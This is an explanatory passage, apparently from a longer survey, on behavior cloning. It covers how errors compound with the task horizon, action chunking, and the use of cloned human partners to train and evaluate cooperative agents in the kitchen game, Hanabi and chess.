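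Their experiments mostly agreed. They varied the horizon for a simulated walking robot and for the Atari game BeamRider, scaling the rewards to keep the expert's total the same, and the clone's shortfall did not grow with the horizon. It did grow in a task that required closing a string of open brackets in the right order, because longer strings need a more complex expert and so gave the model more to learn.

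Interaction with the expert can still help in special cases. In one constructed example, the expert's first action is random and follows a very complicated pattern, but a bad first action is easy to correct with the second. Cloning needs many demonstrations to learn the pattern, while a DAgger learner can get the first action wrong and learn the correction.

### Experts the model cannot match

The bound assumes realizability, meaning that the model can represent the demonstrator's policy. Foster and colleagues ensured this by using a trained program as the expert and giving the clone the same kind of network. Nobody can ensure it with a human demonstrator, because the clone's input may leave out something the person acted on.

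Without realizability, the loss can again grow with the square of the number of steps. Foster and colleagues note that if even the best policy the model can represent disagrees with the demonstrator on 0.1% of steps, a clone trained to minimise the number of disagreements can lose up to about RT × 0.001, which is T² × 0.001 when every step is worth a point. More demonstrations do not reduce this part of the loss. Foster and colleagues also show that the bound does not depend on the horizon under a stricter condition, which limits how far the best policy the model can represent can be from the demonstrator over whole attempts.

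*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments in which the learner sees less of the situation than the expert does. Cloning's errors depended strongly on the horizon, and DAgger's depended on it less. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence in similar tasks where the model could match the expert, so the paper suggests that a learner's inability to match the expert may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a shortage of data.

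Demonstrators who act partly at random raise a separate difficulty, even if the model can represent them exactly. The bound generally shrinks with 1/√n for them, compared with 1/n for a deterministic demonstrator, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. When every step is worth a point, the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss grows with T² instead of T, and Foster and colleagues prove that querying the expert cannot avoid this in general. The growth is linear again if no single action changes the expected remaining score by much in either direction. If the score only records success or failure, the number needed again does not depend on the horizon.

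These results compare the clone with the demonstrator's actual behaviour, including slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study what it takes to match how the demonstrator would act without slips. In their model, the demonstrator follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. They prove that learning from recorded demonstrations alone can require a number of demonstrations that grows with (1 − η)^−(T+2), where T is the horizon. With slips on 5% of steps, this factor is about 190 for a horizon of 100 and about 32,000 for a horizon of 200.

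In a task where every slip leads away from the good route for the rest of the attempt, a demonstration shows the last stage of that route only if the demonstrator has made no earlier slip. That almost never happens in a long task. A learner that can query the demonstrator can go to the late stages itself and ask there, without waiting for a perfect run. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of rounds then grows only polynomially with the horizon.

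They tested this on language models that learned from another model. The tasks included adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher that gave corrupted answers 20% of the time, and solving a set of school mathematics problems. The interactive method far outperformed cloning when the teacher was noisy and did about as well when the teacher was clean. Most of the theory assumes that the learner knows how often and in what way the teacher errs. The researchers can drop this assumption if the good policy is deterministic and errors are not too frequent.

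### Continuous actions and exponential growth

Simchowitz and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion for actions that can take any value in a range, such as steering angles. They constructed problems in which the demonstrator is deterministic and smooth, so small changes in the state cause only small changes in its action. The system it controls is also exponentially stable, so the effect of any nudge dies away quickly. Even so, the clone's error when it acts over T steps is at least 1.05ᵀ times its training error, up to a constant factor and a ceiling. That multiplier is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200.

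The construction relies on two systems with indistinguishable demonstrations. Each state includes two numbers, *x* and *y*. The expert keeps *x* at zero in both systems, so no demonstration shows how to correct *x* once it moves away from zero. Suppose the clone changes its action by *a* for each unit of deviation in *x*. With one choice of the construction's parameters, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 + *a* in the first system and by −0.95 + *a* in the second.

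A correction of −1.2 removes the deviation in one step in the first system, and +0.95 does so in the second. But if the clone applies the first system's correction in the second, the deviation more than doubles at every step. Even the best compromise, −0.125, makes the deviation grow by 7.5% per step in both systems, or about 1,400-fold over 100 steps. x starts slightly off because the problem also includes a curved function that the clone can learn only approximately.

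Both systems would settle down without any control input. The first does so because y pulls x back towards zero. The expert's actions cancel the effect of y on x, so a clone that copies them also removes what kept the system stable. In the simulations, random actions eventually did better than every trained policy. The clone's errors when acting also rose during training while its validation loss fell.

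The proof covers any learning method that uses only demonstrations, provided the resulting policy is smooth, reacts only to the current state, and is either deterministic or equally noisy everywhere. Diffusion policies and action chunking don't meet these conditions, which may be why they did better on this problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself is unstable, no kind of policy can, in general, avoid exponential growth in error.

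Better data can also limit how much errors compound. Plain cloning can keep them under control if the expert's states are spread out enough that the records include small deviations in every direction, along with the expert's responses. Pomerleau's shifted camera images gave the ALVINN network small deviations of this kind.

### Why the two results are compatible

Foster and colleagues count any disagreement as a failure, so their bound is useful only when the clone can match the demonstrator exactly in most attempts. A cloned cook choosing among six actions can do that, but a cloned driver can't. If the demonstrator steers 10 degrees and the clone steers 10.01, they disagree, and small differences like this occur at every step. The probability ρ of a disagreement is then 1, and the bound guarantees only that the clone loses no more than the maximum score.

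Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple example in which a learner sees n exact values of a smooth function on an interval. It can estimate the function to within about 1/n, but the probability that its estimate is exactly right at a new point can be zero. Similarly, a good clone with continuous actions makes tiny errors all the time, instead of the rare mistakes it would make with discrete actions. Whether these tiny errors matter depends on how the system amplifies them.

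The exponential result is also about the worst case. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments had continuous actions, and its clone did not get worse as the horizon grew. So errors can grow exponentially in a stable system, but continuous actions alone do not guarantee that they will.

An obvious way to connect the two settings is to divide the range of actions into bins and train with log loss. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, worked out when this succeeds. Rounding every action to its bin introduces an error that more demonstrations cannot remove. They prove that the resulting loss grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the binned policy gives nearly the same probabilities in nearby states. They also show that errors can still grow exponentially if the policy is smooth only in the ordinary sense,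 meaning that its deterministic action changes gradually with the state.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested the usual explanation for the success of chunking, which is that a robot that makes a new decision only every ten steps has fewer chances to go wrong. They built "delayed" policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations, ordinary one-step clones succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, chunked clones in 89.2% and delayed clones in 94.0%. Making fewer decisions therefore cannot be the main reason chunking helped on these tasks.

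Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older observation contains less accumulated error, so it is more like the training data. They prove that delay and chunking reduce the worst-case growth of errors by the same amount in smooth, deterministic systems. In experiments, delay did not always match chunking. On Tool-Hang, a task that requires precision, one-step clones succeeded in 28.0% of attempts, delayed clones in 51.6% and chunked clones in 75.2%. They attribute the gap between delayed and chunked clones to the chunked policy learning to predict actions from observations of many different ages, which works like averaging several models.

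Human habits also contributed to the errors. People opening a drawer tended to pause for several steps once the gripper reached the handle. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so a clone that sees only the current state can't tell how long it has been waiting. It learns to wait or move with some probability, and may move too early. An observation from before the pause helps it judge how long it has waited. Across the 90 tasks, the best predictor of a person's action was what the robot's cameras showed ten steps earlier. This delay resembles the time lag that Sammut and colleagues built into their flight clones.

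### When the other cook reacts

Mario's obstacle stayed where it was, but a human partner responds to what the clone does. The partner is therefore part of the system that turns the clone's action into the next state. The bounds above assume that this system works the same way in training and in use, but in the kitchen records the partner was responding to a person rather than to the clone.

Suppose a cloned cook arrives at the pot with the third onion and stops, because demonstrators sometimes paused there. A human demonstrator would have dropped the onion in a moment later, but the clone stays still for ten steps. Its partner concludes that it's waiting for something, puts down the dish they were carrying and fetches another onion. Now both cooks are holding an onion in front of a pot that needs only one, and the dish is on the counter. The clone's small timing error and its partner's sensible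 response have led to a situation that may never appear in the demonstrations, even if each part of it does.

Even rare oddities are enough to cause this shift. If the clone does something that puzzles its partner on 1% of steps, about 98% of 400-step games will contain at least one such action. The shift can also begin before the clone makes any mistake, if the new partner has habits that nobody in the recorded games had, such as always leaving dishes beside the pot.

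How much a mistake hurts performance then depends on the partner as well as the clone. A patient partner who steps aside and finishes the job makes recovery easy, which keeps Ross and colleagues' u small. But if the partner steps the same way as the clone each time they meet in an aisle, or waits for it to move, the clone can get stuck, as Mario did at his obstacle. A clone with the same error rate can therefore lose a few steps with one person and most of the game with another.

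The remedies from robotics do not automatically work with human partners. Delayed and chunked policies rely on older observations, which is reasonable when the robot is handling something that stays in place, such as a drawer. In a shared kitchen, a clone that acts on what it saw ten steps ago also responds to its partner ten steps late. DAgger could collect labels for the missing joint situations, but only if people play with the half-trained clone while an expert labels the resulting states. As the clone improves, its partners will treat it differently, so some situations labelled in early rounds will no longer occur and new ones will appear.

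## Clones used as stand-ins for human partners

Training an agent by reinforcement learning takes millions of steps of play, far more than any person would be willing to do. Engineers who want an agent to work with people can instead have it practise with one clone and test it with another. Carroll and colleagues built the kitchen game to find out whether this practice produces a better partner for real people than self-play does.

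Self-play became known for its success in competitive games such as Go, where a weak opponent does the agent no harm. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show that a weak partner can harm the agent when the game is cooperative. In the competitive game, the agent picks a move that earns it 3 points if the opponent replies well and 7 if the opponent replies poorly. In the cooperative game, it picks a move that earns 8 points if the partner replies well but only 1, the worst result in the game, if the partner replies poorly. Self-play does not prepare the agent for a poor reply, because it trains with a skilled copy of itself that rarely makes one.

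### Five kitchens and a few dozen players

The rules are the same in every kitchen, but the layout determines what the cooks have to coordinate.

| Layout | What makes it hard | Human games kept | Clones playing with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks collide easily in a small space | 16 | Mostly close to the human average |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | 17 | Mostly close to the human average |
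| Coordination Ring | The cooks share a narrow loop and block each other if they go opposite ways | 16 | Mostly close to the human average |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone | 12 | Well below the human average |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter is faster than carrying them round it | 15 | Well below the human average |

Carroll and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and recorded them playing in pairs for about 1,200 steps per game. They discarded games that ended early. They also discarded games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could score alone, so the clones never learned from the weakest pairs.

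They then randomly split each layout's games into two halves and trained a clone on each half. The practice clone served as a partner during training, and the test clone stood in for a person the agent had not trained with. Each clone learned from about 18,000 state-action pairs. Because this was so little data, the researchers represented the kitchen with 64 hand-picked numbers, such as the relative positions of the partner, the nearest onion and the nearest pot at each stage of cooking. The neural network was also small, with two layers of 64 units.

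Training runs with different random starting values give slightly different clones. Carroll and colleagues did five runs for each clone and chose one by hand, making sure the test clone scored slightly higher than the practice clone. They reasoned that a real person usually plays better than a clone of that person.

### Practising with one clone and meeting another

The test clone's teammates included the practice clone, self-play agents and the clone-trained agent. The self-play agents had trained either with copies of themselves or with one another in a population of three. The clone-trained agent had learned by reinforcement learning alongside the practice clone, whose moves were treated as part of how the kitchen works.

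In most layouts, an agent that trained with a competent clone from the start never learned to cook well, because the clone was already earning points without its help. Carroll and colleagues therefore started the agent in self-play, paired with a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the clone. This was unnecessary in the Forced Coordination layout, where neither cook can score alone.

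Two self-play agents scored very highly together. When paired with the test clone, they scored so much lower that they struggled to match the practice clone as a teammate. The agent trained with a clone generally did best.

Part of the drop was unavoidable, because the test clone is a weaker cook than a self-play agent. To find out how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the test clone. Its score is a rough ceiling for what any teammate could achieve with that clone. The self-play agents scored well below this ceiling. The agent trained with the practice clone came closer, and the remaining gap reflects differences between the two clones.

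The agents' behaviour helps explain the scores. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and waited for its soup while their partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually went the same way round the loop for each part of the task, and kept bumping into a person coming the other way until the person gave up. The clone-trained agent used both pots and tended to adapt to the person's route when it carried onions.

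### Sixty people

Sixty people then played all five layouts, each with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both kinds of self-play agent in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Across all layouts, its advantage was statistically significant (p = .01 against plain self-play, p < .01 against the population). In some cases, a person and the clone-trained agent scored significantly more than two people did together.

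The advantage over plain self-play is less certain than it appears from these figures. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games from the analysis, some because the recording was faulty and others because the participant mainly watched the agent or got in its way. They suspect that these uncooperative participants, who knew they were playing with an AI, were testing where it would fail. When the researchers put the uncooperative games back in, the p-value rose to .06. Those games are relevant evidence because agents in everyday use will meet people who behave like this.

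None of the sixty participants played with a clone as a teammate. Carroll and colleagues infer that a clone would have done worse than the agent trained to play with a clone in the layouts where that agent beat human pairs, because a clone rarely plays better than the people it copies.

### Stuck clones and looping planners

The clones sometimes repeated an action that changed nothing, such as walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone move at random once it had spent three steps in the same position. They saw no other effect on how the clones played, but the rule means the clones had not learned from people how to get unstuck.

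A more serious failure occurred when a planning program relied on a clone to predict its partner's actions. The planner searched for the best sequence of moves given the predicted action in each state. To keep the search manageable, the researchers made the clones deterministic by always taking the most likely action, and they ran the planner on only two layouts. The planner did well when it predicted the test clone using an exact copy. When it used the practice clone instead, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and so earned few points or none.

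A small prediction error can trap the planner and its partner in a loop. Suppose the planner steps aside because the practice clone would walk through the gap, but the test clone stays put. The planner steps back, the kitchen returns to its earlier state, and the planner again predicts that its partner will walk through. Because both policies are deterministic, the cycle repeats indefinitely, whereas a person would have broken it within seconds.

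In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clones performed poorly even when paired with copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues think this is why training with the clones helped less in those two layouts.

The clones also failed to adapt to their partners, while real people learned an agent's habits within a single game. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents always carried soup to the counter by going right and then down, even when someone was blocking the way on the right. People noticed this and moved. The test clone could not, so testing with it probably exaggerated how badly self-play agents do with people. This may be why the clone-trained agent's lead was smaller in the study with real people. The clone-trained agent had also never practised with a partner who learns, so it had no chance to learn to make use of one.

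### Whether variety alone would do

A clone pauses, wanders and takes odd turns, so an agent that practises with one sees many more situations than it would in self-play. The clone-trained agent may have improved because of this variety, whether or not the clone resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues raised this explanation but thought it unlikely. They pointed out that training in a population should also add variety, yet it did not help. They also noted that a planner can handle any situation, yet planners that assumed an optimal partner did badly with the test clone.

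Neither point is conclusive, because the population had only three agents, all with the same type of network, and the planner's main problem seems to have been that it assumed its partner would move as fast as possible.

Later experiments further support the variety explanation. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) paired each of 400 people with one of five agents in a simple navigation game. The person and the agent each walk to one of two goals on an 8-by-8 grid, and they score only if they reach goals of the same shape without colliding. One agent was trained with a clone fitted to about 136,000 recorded human moves. Another was trained by Fictitious Co-Play, which uses no human data and instead pairs the agent with self-play agents saved at different stages of their training. Both did better with people than an agent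 trained by plain self-play, and the difference between the two was not significant.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to kitchens in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained a set of self-play partners on computer-generated kitchens, then trained another agent to work with all of them. The agent's training included no human data and neither of the two layouts, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, in which 73 people played with it. It still scored higher with these players than agents trained with five other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play.

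This agent also adjusted to its partner. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it put its onion in the nearest pot when a well-trained partner was likely to add another, but went to finish filling the other pot when the partner was a beginner. Carroll and colleagues had attributed this kind of adaptability to practice with a clone. Zhang and colleagues showed that good teamwork in this game does not require human data, but they did not include a clone-trained agent in the comparison, so they could not tell whether variety works better than a clone.

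However, not every unfamiliar partner is useful. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) trained clones so poor that they never delivered a soup. Agents that practised with these clones did worse with simulated people than self-play agents did. A practice partner has to be competent enough for the agent to learn teamwork from it, but the source of that competence doesn't matter.

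### Tests for rare situations

An average score over ordinary games barely reflects situations that rarely come up in them. Programmers handle a similar problem with unit tests, which check that a program gives the right result in one particular case. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) wrote such tests for the kitchen.

Each test puts the agent in a situation where the right response is obvious. Some tests concern the state of the kitchen. For example, if a finished soup is on a counter, the agent should pick it up and serve it. Others concern the partner, who may be carrying a soup down an aisle that the agent is blocking. A third group requires memory, such as noticing that the partner has not moved for some time and taking over their jobs.

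Knott and colleagues collected new human games in four new layouts and used the tests to compare several ways of training an agent. No agent passed more than 65% of the tests. Practising with 20 clones instead of one raised the test results and the average score. The 20 clones learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting values, because there were too few games to fit a clone to each person.

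Starting practice games from situations taken from human play made agents better at the tests but left their average score unchanged or lower. Knott and colleagues had measured that score by pairing the agents with held-out clones and hand-written models of human cooks. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the change was useless or harmful.

The hand-written models were meant to avoid the clones' erratic behaviour in unfamiliar situations. They choose a job, such as delivering a soup, and then plan a route, with adjustable amounts of hesitation and error. At its most capable settings, this type of model passed 86% of the kitchen tests and 95% of the partner tests that needed no memory. Yet agents that practised with such models generally did worse than those that practised with clones. Knott and colleagues suspect that the models varied so much that learning to work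 with all of them was too hard.

### Starting a clone from good play

Yang, Carroll and Dragan's clones failed because they had to cover many layouts. They read the full state of the kitchen, since a hand-picked list of features that works in every layout would be hard to design, and they had only 20 games to learn from, one in each of 20 layouts. The data came from a simulated person fitted partly to human records, so the researchers could compare each clone with a known original.

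This person waited on about 55% of steps, as real players do because the game runs fast. The clones learned to give waiting too much probability, which let them predict most of the data easily but left them unable to cook effectively.

To fix this, the researchers trained a self-play agent across a huge range of layouts, copied its network, and then trained the copy on the 20 human games. Because the copy could already make soup, it only had to learn from those games how people differ from a near-perfect cook. The method assumes that people's behaviour is closer to optimal play than to random play, which is reasonable for making soup but may not hold in tasks that most people do badly.

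The new clones delivered soups in unfamiliar layouts, and agents that practised with them got the highest scores on almost all five test layouts, though sometimes by small margins. But the new clones' prediction losses were almost identical to those of the clones that never served anything, so an engineer who compared practice partners by loss alone could easily have picked the useless ones. Yang and colleagues tested the agents only with simulated people, so the gain has not been shown with real ones.

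### Partners who guess what the agent is doing

People adjust their plans to what they have seen an agent doing. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues give the example of a fire that can only be put out with both an extinguisher and a hydrant. The hydrant is close to the person, so an agent trained with an ordinary clone will fetch the distant extinguisher. But if the agent visibly heads for the hydrant, the person may fetch the extinguisher instead, which is faster for the pair in this layout.

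To build partners who behave like this, they combined a clone with a model of what the person believes about the agent's goal. After each of the agent's moves, the belief in a goal g changes according to Bayes' rule:

B(g) ∝ λ(g) × π(a₁ | s₁, g) × π(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

Here λ(g) is the probability the person gave to goal g at the start, and each π is the probability that the clone would make the observed move if it were heading for g. Suppose the star and the triangle are equally likely at first, and the agent takes two steps upwards. If each step has probability 0.6 when heading for the star and 0.3 when heading for the triangle, the person's belief in the star rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one step and 4/5 after two. The simulated person then heads for their own star. Their policy now depends on the agent's past actions as well as the current state.

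In the 400-person study, an agent that had practised with these partners did significantly better with real people than any of the other four agents, including one that had practised with an ordinary clone. This is a little surprising, because people were bad at guessing goals. In a separate experiment with 300 people, participants identified the goal of an agent whose moves were not chosen to reveal it only 55 to 60% of the time, barely better than chance. Goals were easier to identify when agents had been rewarded in training for moves that revealed them.

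The agent can also adapt to its partner, as in *CooT* (2025), where it uses earlier rounds with a partner to adjust its play in later ones. Thirty-six people played 32 rounds each in Coordination Ring, and half of them chose this agent as their favourite partner. Another approach is to train the agent with partners produced by a generative model, as in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025).

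### Search that stays close to a clone

In the card game Hanabi, players give each other hints and can see everyone's cards except their own. A team scores up to 25 points, but gets nothing if it makes three mistakes. An agent that practises with a clone may learn moves that no person would make, which happen to draw a helpful response from the clone but confuse real partners.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* tackles this problem by penalising moves that the clone finds unlikely. A search program estimates the final score Q(a) that would follow from each possible move a, and the agent then chooses moves with probability:

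P(a) ∝ π(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

In this formula, π(a) is the clone's probability for the move, and λ sets how closely the agent follows the clone. Suppose the clone gives a hint with probability 0.8 and plays a card with probability 0.2, while the search estimates that playing the card would earn one point more. The agent then plays the card 22% of the time with λ = 10, 40% with λ = 1, and 93% with λ = 0.25.

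The researchers trained the original clone on about 235,000 games from an online board-game site and then used this rule at three stages. First, they generated new games at several values of λ and fitted to them a better model of human play, which could imitate both average and strong players. Next, they used this model to train an agent by reinforcement learning, adding a bonus for moves to which the original clone assigned high probability. Finally, during real games, they added a search that stayed close to the agent's trained policy but could catch serious blunders.

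Fifty-six people of mixed ability played one game with this agent and one with an agent that had simply practised with the original clone. The new agent averaged 17.2 points and the simpler one 16.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Both did better than human experts, who averaged 14.5 points when they partnered the same people without any chance to agree on conventions. In repeated games with expert players, the new agent averaged 22.2 points and had a perfect score in 32% of games, compared with 21.2 points and 23% for the simpler one. These differences fall just short of the usual standard of significance (p = .097 and p = .058).

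### A public test with cloned partners

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses clones as partners in a standard test for Hanabi agents. Researchers can register an agent to play 1,000 games with these human-like partners on a server, and its average score appears on a public leaderboard. They get 3,079 human games to train on but no copy of the clones, so they cannot tune their agents to them.

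The partners started as clones of players on the site hanab.live, trained on about 101,000 two-player and 47,000 three-player games. These clones read the whole history of the game, so an unexpected move by a teammate can change what they do later. They were still too brittle to use unmodified. In self-play, they lost all their points in 11 to 18% of two-player games and 66 to 76% of three-player games.

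Dizdarević and colleagues therefore trained the clones further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the original clone's probabilities. Afterwards the clones lost all their points in fewer than 1 in 200 games, but they became somewhat less accurate at predicting what people did. In the two-player game, both partners' accuracy fell to 63%, a drop of 3 percentage points for one and 8 for the other.

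The first leaderboard results show that predicting people and playing well with human-like partners are different skills. A clone trained on the small public dataset had the lowest prediction loss of the two-player entries but averaged only 2.1 points. An agent that had practised with such a clone was very bad at predicting people but averaged 19.4. Off-Belief Learning, which uses no human data, came first with 21.0.

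Fictitious Co-Play averaged only 14.0 points in two-player Hanabi despite training with 144 saved partners, so practising with a clone provided something that this kind of variety did not. A likely reason is that Hanabi players depend on shared conventions, which self-play agents would find only by chance. In the three-player game, though, the two methods scored almost the same, at 11.9 and 11.6. The comparison may also favour agents that practised with clones, because the test partners were themselves derived from clones.

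### How well clones predict results with people

Scores with clones usually overestimate scores with people. The simple Hanabi agent averaged 23.2 points with the clone it had practised with and 16.7 with the 56 people. That gap is extreme because the agent had adapted to that clone, but learned partners can also inflate the scores of agents that have never played with them before. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) tested four kitchen agents with learned models of human players and with a group of students. All four agents had trained with populations of simulated partners. They included HSP, from the paper by Yu, Gao and colleagues on biased partners, and Fictitious Co-Play (FCP).

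| Agent | Counter Circuit: models | Counter Circuit: people | Forced Coordination: models | Forced Coordination: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 100 | 76 | 200 | 57 |
| MEP | 140 | 50 | 180 | 44 |
| HSP | 160 | 41 | 180 | 61 |
| FCP | 100 | 23 | 120 | 35 |

Every agent scored lower with people than with the models. Shorter games could explain the lower scores, but not the change in ranking in Counter Circuit, where the agent that did best with the models came third with people and one of the two weakest came first. The ranking changed less in Forced Coordination, where FCP came last with both the models and people. With only 36 participants, chance may explain some of the changes in ranking.

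Tests with clones have done better at detecting large differences between agents. In Carroll and colleagues' study, the clone-trained agent beat self-play with both the test clone and people, although the margin was larger with the clone. Zhang and colleagues' agent came first with both clones and the study's 73 human participants.

A test with clones is least reliable when an agent's strength depends on how people respond to it. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues tried their five agents in simulation with an ordinary clone before the 400-person study. The agent that had practised with goal-guessing partners came fourth with the clone but first with real people. It also came first in simulation when the researchers used a simulated partner that guesses goals. The ordinary clone had ranked the agent too low because it did not react as people do.

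Even an accurate prediction of an agent's score may not show what the agent is like to work with. Biswas and colleagues counted how often one cook did something that the other could build on, such as putting an onion on the counter for the other to take. In Counter Circuit, where one cook can do the whole job alone, the agents ignored 70 to 98% of the opportunities that people gave them. The score in this layout correlated only weakly with the number of successful handovers (0.19, compared with 0.81 in Forced Coordination). COLE had the highest average score with people in Counter Circuit but ignored 70% of their attempts to cooperate.

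## One policy fitted to many different people

Most clones that stand in for a human partner learn from several people's demonstrations. Carroll and colleagues trained their kitchen clones this way, and the input did not identify the player. Training then has to fit one policy to people who may do the task in quite different ways, and the resulting policy can be one that none of them follows.

### What pooling leaves out

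Suppose person i follows the policy πᵢ. If the clone's input does not show who is acting, log loss pushes its policy towards the following mixture:

π_pool(a | s) = Σᵢ P(i | s) πᵢ(a | s)

Here P(i | s) is the probability that a recorded visit to state s came from person i. These weights depend on the state, so they may not match each person's share of the demonstrations. Suppose two cooks each contribute 10,000 steps, and the first spends 2% of them holding an onion in front of a full pot while the second spends 8%. The second cook's weight in that state is 0.8, so the clone will get out of it mostly the way the second, clumsier cook does.

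The mixture correctly describes what the group does in each state. It loses the connection between one person's choices in different states. Leaving aside the kitchen's own responses, which are the same in both cases, the probability of a whole series of actions is:

- for the real group: Σᵢ wᵢ Πₜ πᵢ(aₜ | sₜ), where wᵢ is person i's share of the games
- for the pooled clone: Πₜ Σᵢ P(i | sₜ) πᵢ(aₜ | sₜ)

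In the first expression, a person is picked once and plays the whole game, while in the second a new person is in effect picked at every step.

### Four junctions

In a hypothetical ring-shaped kitchen, a cook has to choose a direction at four junctions in each game. Half of the recorded games come from Ana, who always goes clockwise, and half from Ben, who always goes anticlockwise. The state includes the cook's position and what they are carrying, but not which way they went before.

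At every junction, the pooled policy gives each direction a probability of 0.5. A clone that samples from it goes the same way all four times with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 1/8. In seven games out of eight, it changes direction at least once, which neither Ana nor Ben ever did. A partner who has just learned to keep out of its way will then meet it coming from the other side. Always taking the more common action would keep the clone consistent, but if Ana had supplied slightly more data, the clone would never play Ben's way.

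A clone that also sees its earlier choices has to guess only at the first junction.

| Clone's input | Average log loss over the four junctions, in total | Games with one direction throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | 2.77 | 1 in 8 |
| Current state and earlier choices | 0.69 | All |
| Current state and the person's identity | 0 | All |

A clone can infer the cook's identity from the history this quickly only because Ana and Ben never vary. If Ana instead went clockwise 80% of the time and Ben 20%, the probability that the cook is Ana would be 0.8 after one clockwise choice. The next choice would then be clockwise with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, rising to 0.76 after two clockwise choices. A clone given Ana's identity would choose clockwise with probability 0.8 from the start.

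Using history as an input also creates a risk. Once the clone acts, the history includes its own earlier choices, so a single wrong choice gives it a mix of Ana's habits and Ben's that never appeared in the training data.

### Skill, convention and goal

How much it matters that the demonstrator's identity is missing depends on how the people differ. If they differ in skill, meaning how well they carry out what they are trying to do, filtering demonstrations by score can deal with that. But Ana and Ben differ only in convention, an arbitrary choice between equally good ways of doing the task. They score the same, so filtering by score can't separate them, and all the damage comes from mixing their demonstrations. People can also have different goals. A clone trained on one cook who makes onion soup and another who makes tomato soup may put both ingredients in the same pot.

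Swapping partners gives a rough test for a difference in convention. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) swap partners between two pairs of simulated cooks and divide the new pairs' total score by the original pairs' total. If each original pair scores 200 and each new pair scores 20, the ratio is 40/400, or 0.1, so the original pairs cook well but in incompatible ways. If the original pairs score 200 and 100 and both new pairs score 150, the ratio is 1, even though the original pairs differ in skill.

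A single observation often fits more than one of these explanations. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who always leaves the bulky objects to a household robot. The person may have chosen this division of labour or may be unable to lift the objects. The robot has to distinguish the two, because a plan in which the person carries the sofa fails if they can't lift it.

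### One skilled operator or six mixed ones

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) measured what happens when a clone learns from several people instead of one. People remotely steered simulated robot arms. For each task, one experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations, and a group of six gave 50 each, for a total of 300. Two of the six were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced.

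One clone received only the current state, and another used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. In the Can task, a robot arm moves a drinks can to another bin. In Square, it fits a square nut onto a rod. In Transport, two arms pass a hammer between them.

| Task | Current state only: one operator | Current state only: six operators | With history: one operator | With history: six operators |
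|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 95.3% | 86.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Square | 78.7% | 52.7% | 84.0% | 78.0% |
| Transport | 17.3% | 11.3% | 71.3% | 65.3% |

On Square, switching from one operator's demonstrations to those of six lowered the memoryless clone's success rate by 26 percentage points and that of the clone with history by only 6, even though the six operators together supplied 100 more demonstrations.

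The six operators were also less skilled on average, so the result cannot be blamed on variety alone. Trained on only the 100 Square demonstrations from the two experienced operators, the memoryless clone succeeded in 58.7% of attempts and the clone with history in 66.0%. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the 100 demonstrations from the two inexperienced operators, the memoryless clone's success rate fell to 46.7%, while that of the clone with history rose to 73.3%.

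This is what one would expect if history lets a clone keep to one operator's way of working, but history has other benefits too. It raised the success rate on Transport by 54 points whether the clone learned from six operators or only one. History also does not always make up for mixed data. When the clones worked from camera images instead of exact object positions, the one with history succeeded in 72.0% of Transport attempts after learning from one operator and 42.0% after learning from six.

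### Chess players with the same rating

Chess allows a cleaner comparison because ratings let researchers hold skill roughly constant. Maia is a family of clones trained on games from the website Lichess, with a separate model for each of nine rating levels. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a Maia model further on the games of a single player, and did this separately for 400 players. They tested each model on games it had not seen, skipping the first five moves by each side because players repeat their openings.

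| Games the player had played | Moves predicted by the Maia model nearest in rating | Moves predicted by the personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

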